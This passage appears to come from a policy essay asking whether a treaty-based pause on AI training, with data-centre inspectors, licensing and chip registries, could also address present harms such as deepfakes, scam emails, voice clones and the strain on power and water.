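Inspectors would miss much of the harm even inside a monitored data centre, because their job would be to tell permitted work from forbidden training, and generating a fake nude or a scam email is inference. Some proposed checks also protect privacy by confirming what kind of computation ran without revealing the data. Inspectors who read customers' requests could find more abuse, but they would also see medical questions and private letters. Under the MIRI draft, some inspectors would work for the Chinese or American government, and few countries would want either government reading their citizens' messages.

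Licensing could help more with present harms. The MIRI draft's approval rule would probably cover models like Flux, and governments could add conditions to it, such as a test for child abuse images or, for voice models, a way to confirm the speaker's consent. Proposals that require approval only for much larger training runs would miss most image and voice models. Users could still remove some safeguards from open-weight models.

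The registries could help with power and water too. If utilities knew where companies had installed chips and how much electricity the chips drew, they could forecast demand better and charge households for fewer unnecessary power stations. This would require an agreement to share the records, because a treaty body worried about military secrets might otherwise keep them confidential.

Adding duties on present harms to a pause could make it harder to agree on and run. Negotiators would have more to argue about, and an inspectorate might have to divide its staff between looking for secret training and handling complaints about voice clones. A consumer agency or the police could handle most of those complaints without waiting for a treaty, if lawmakers gave them the powers and staff.
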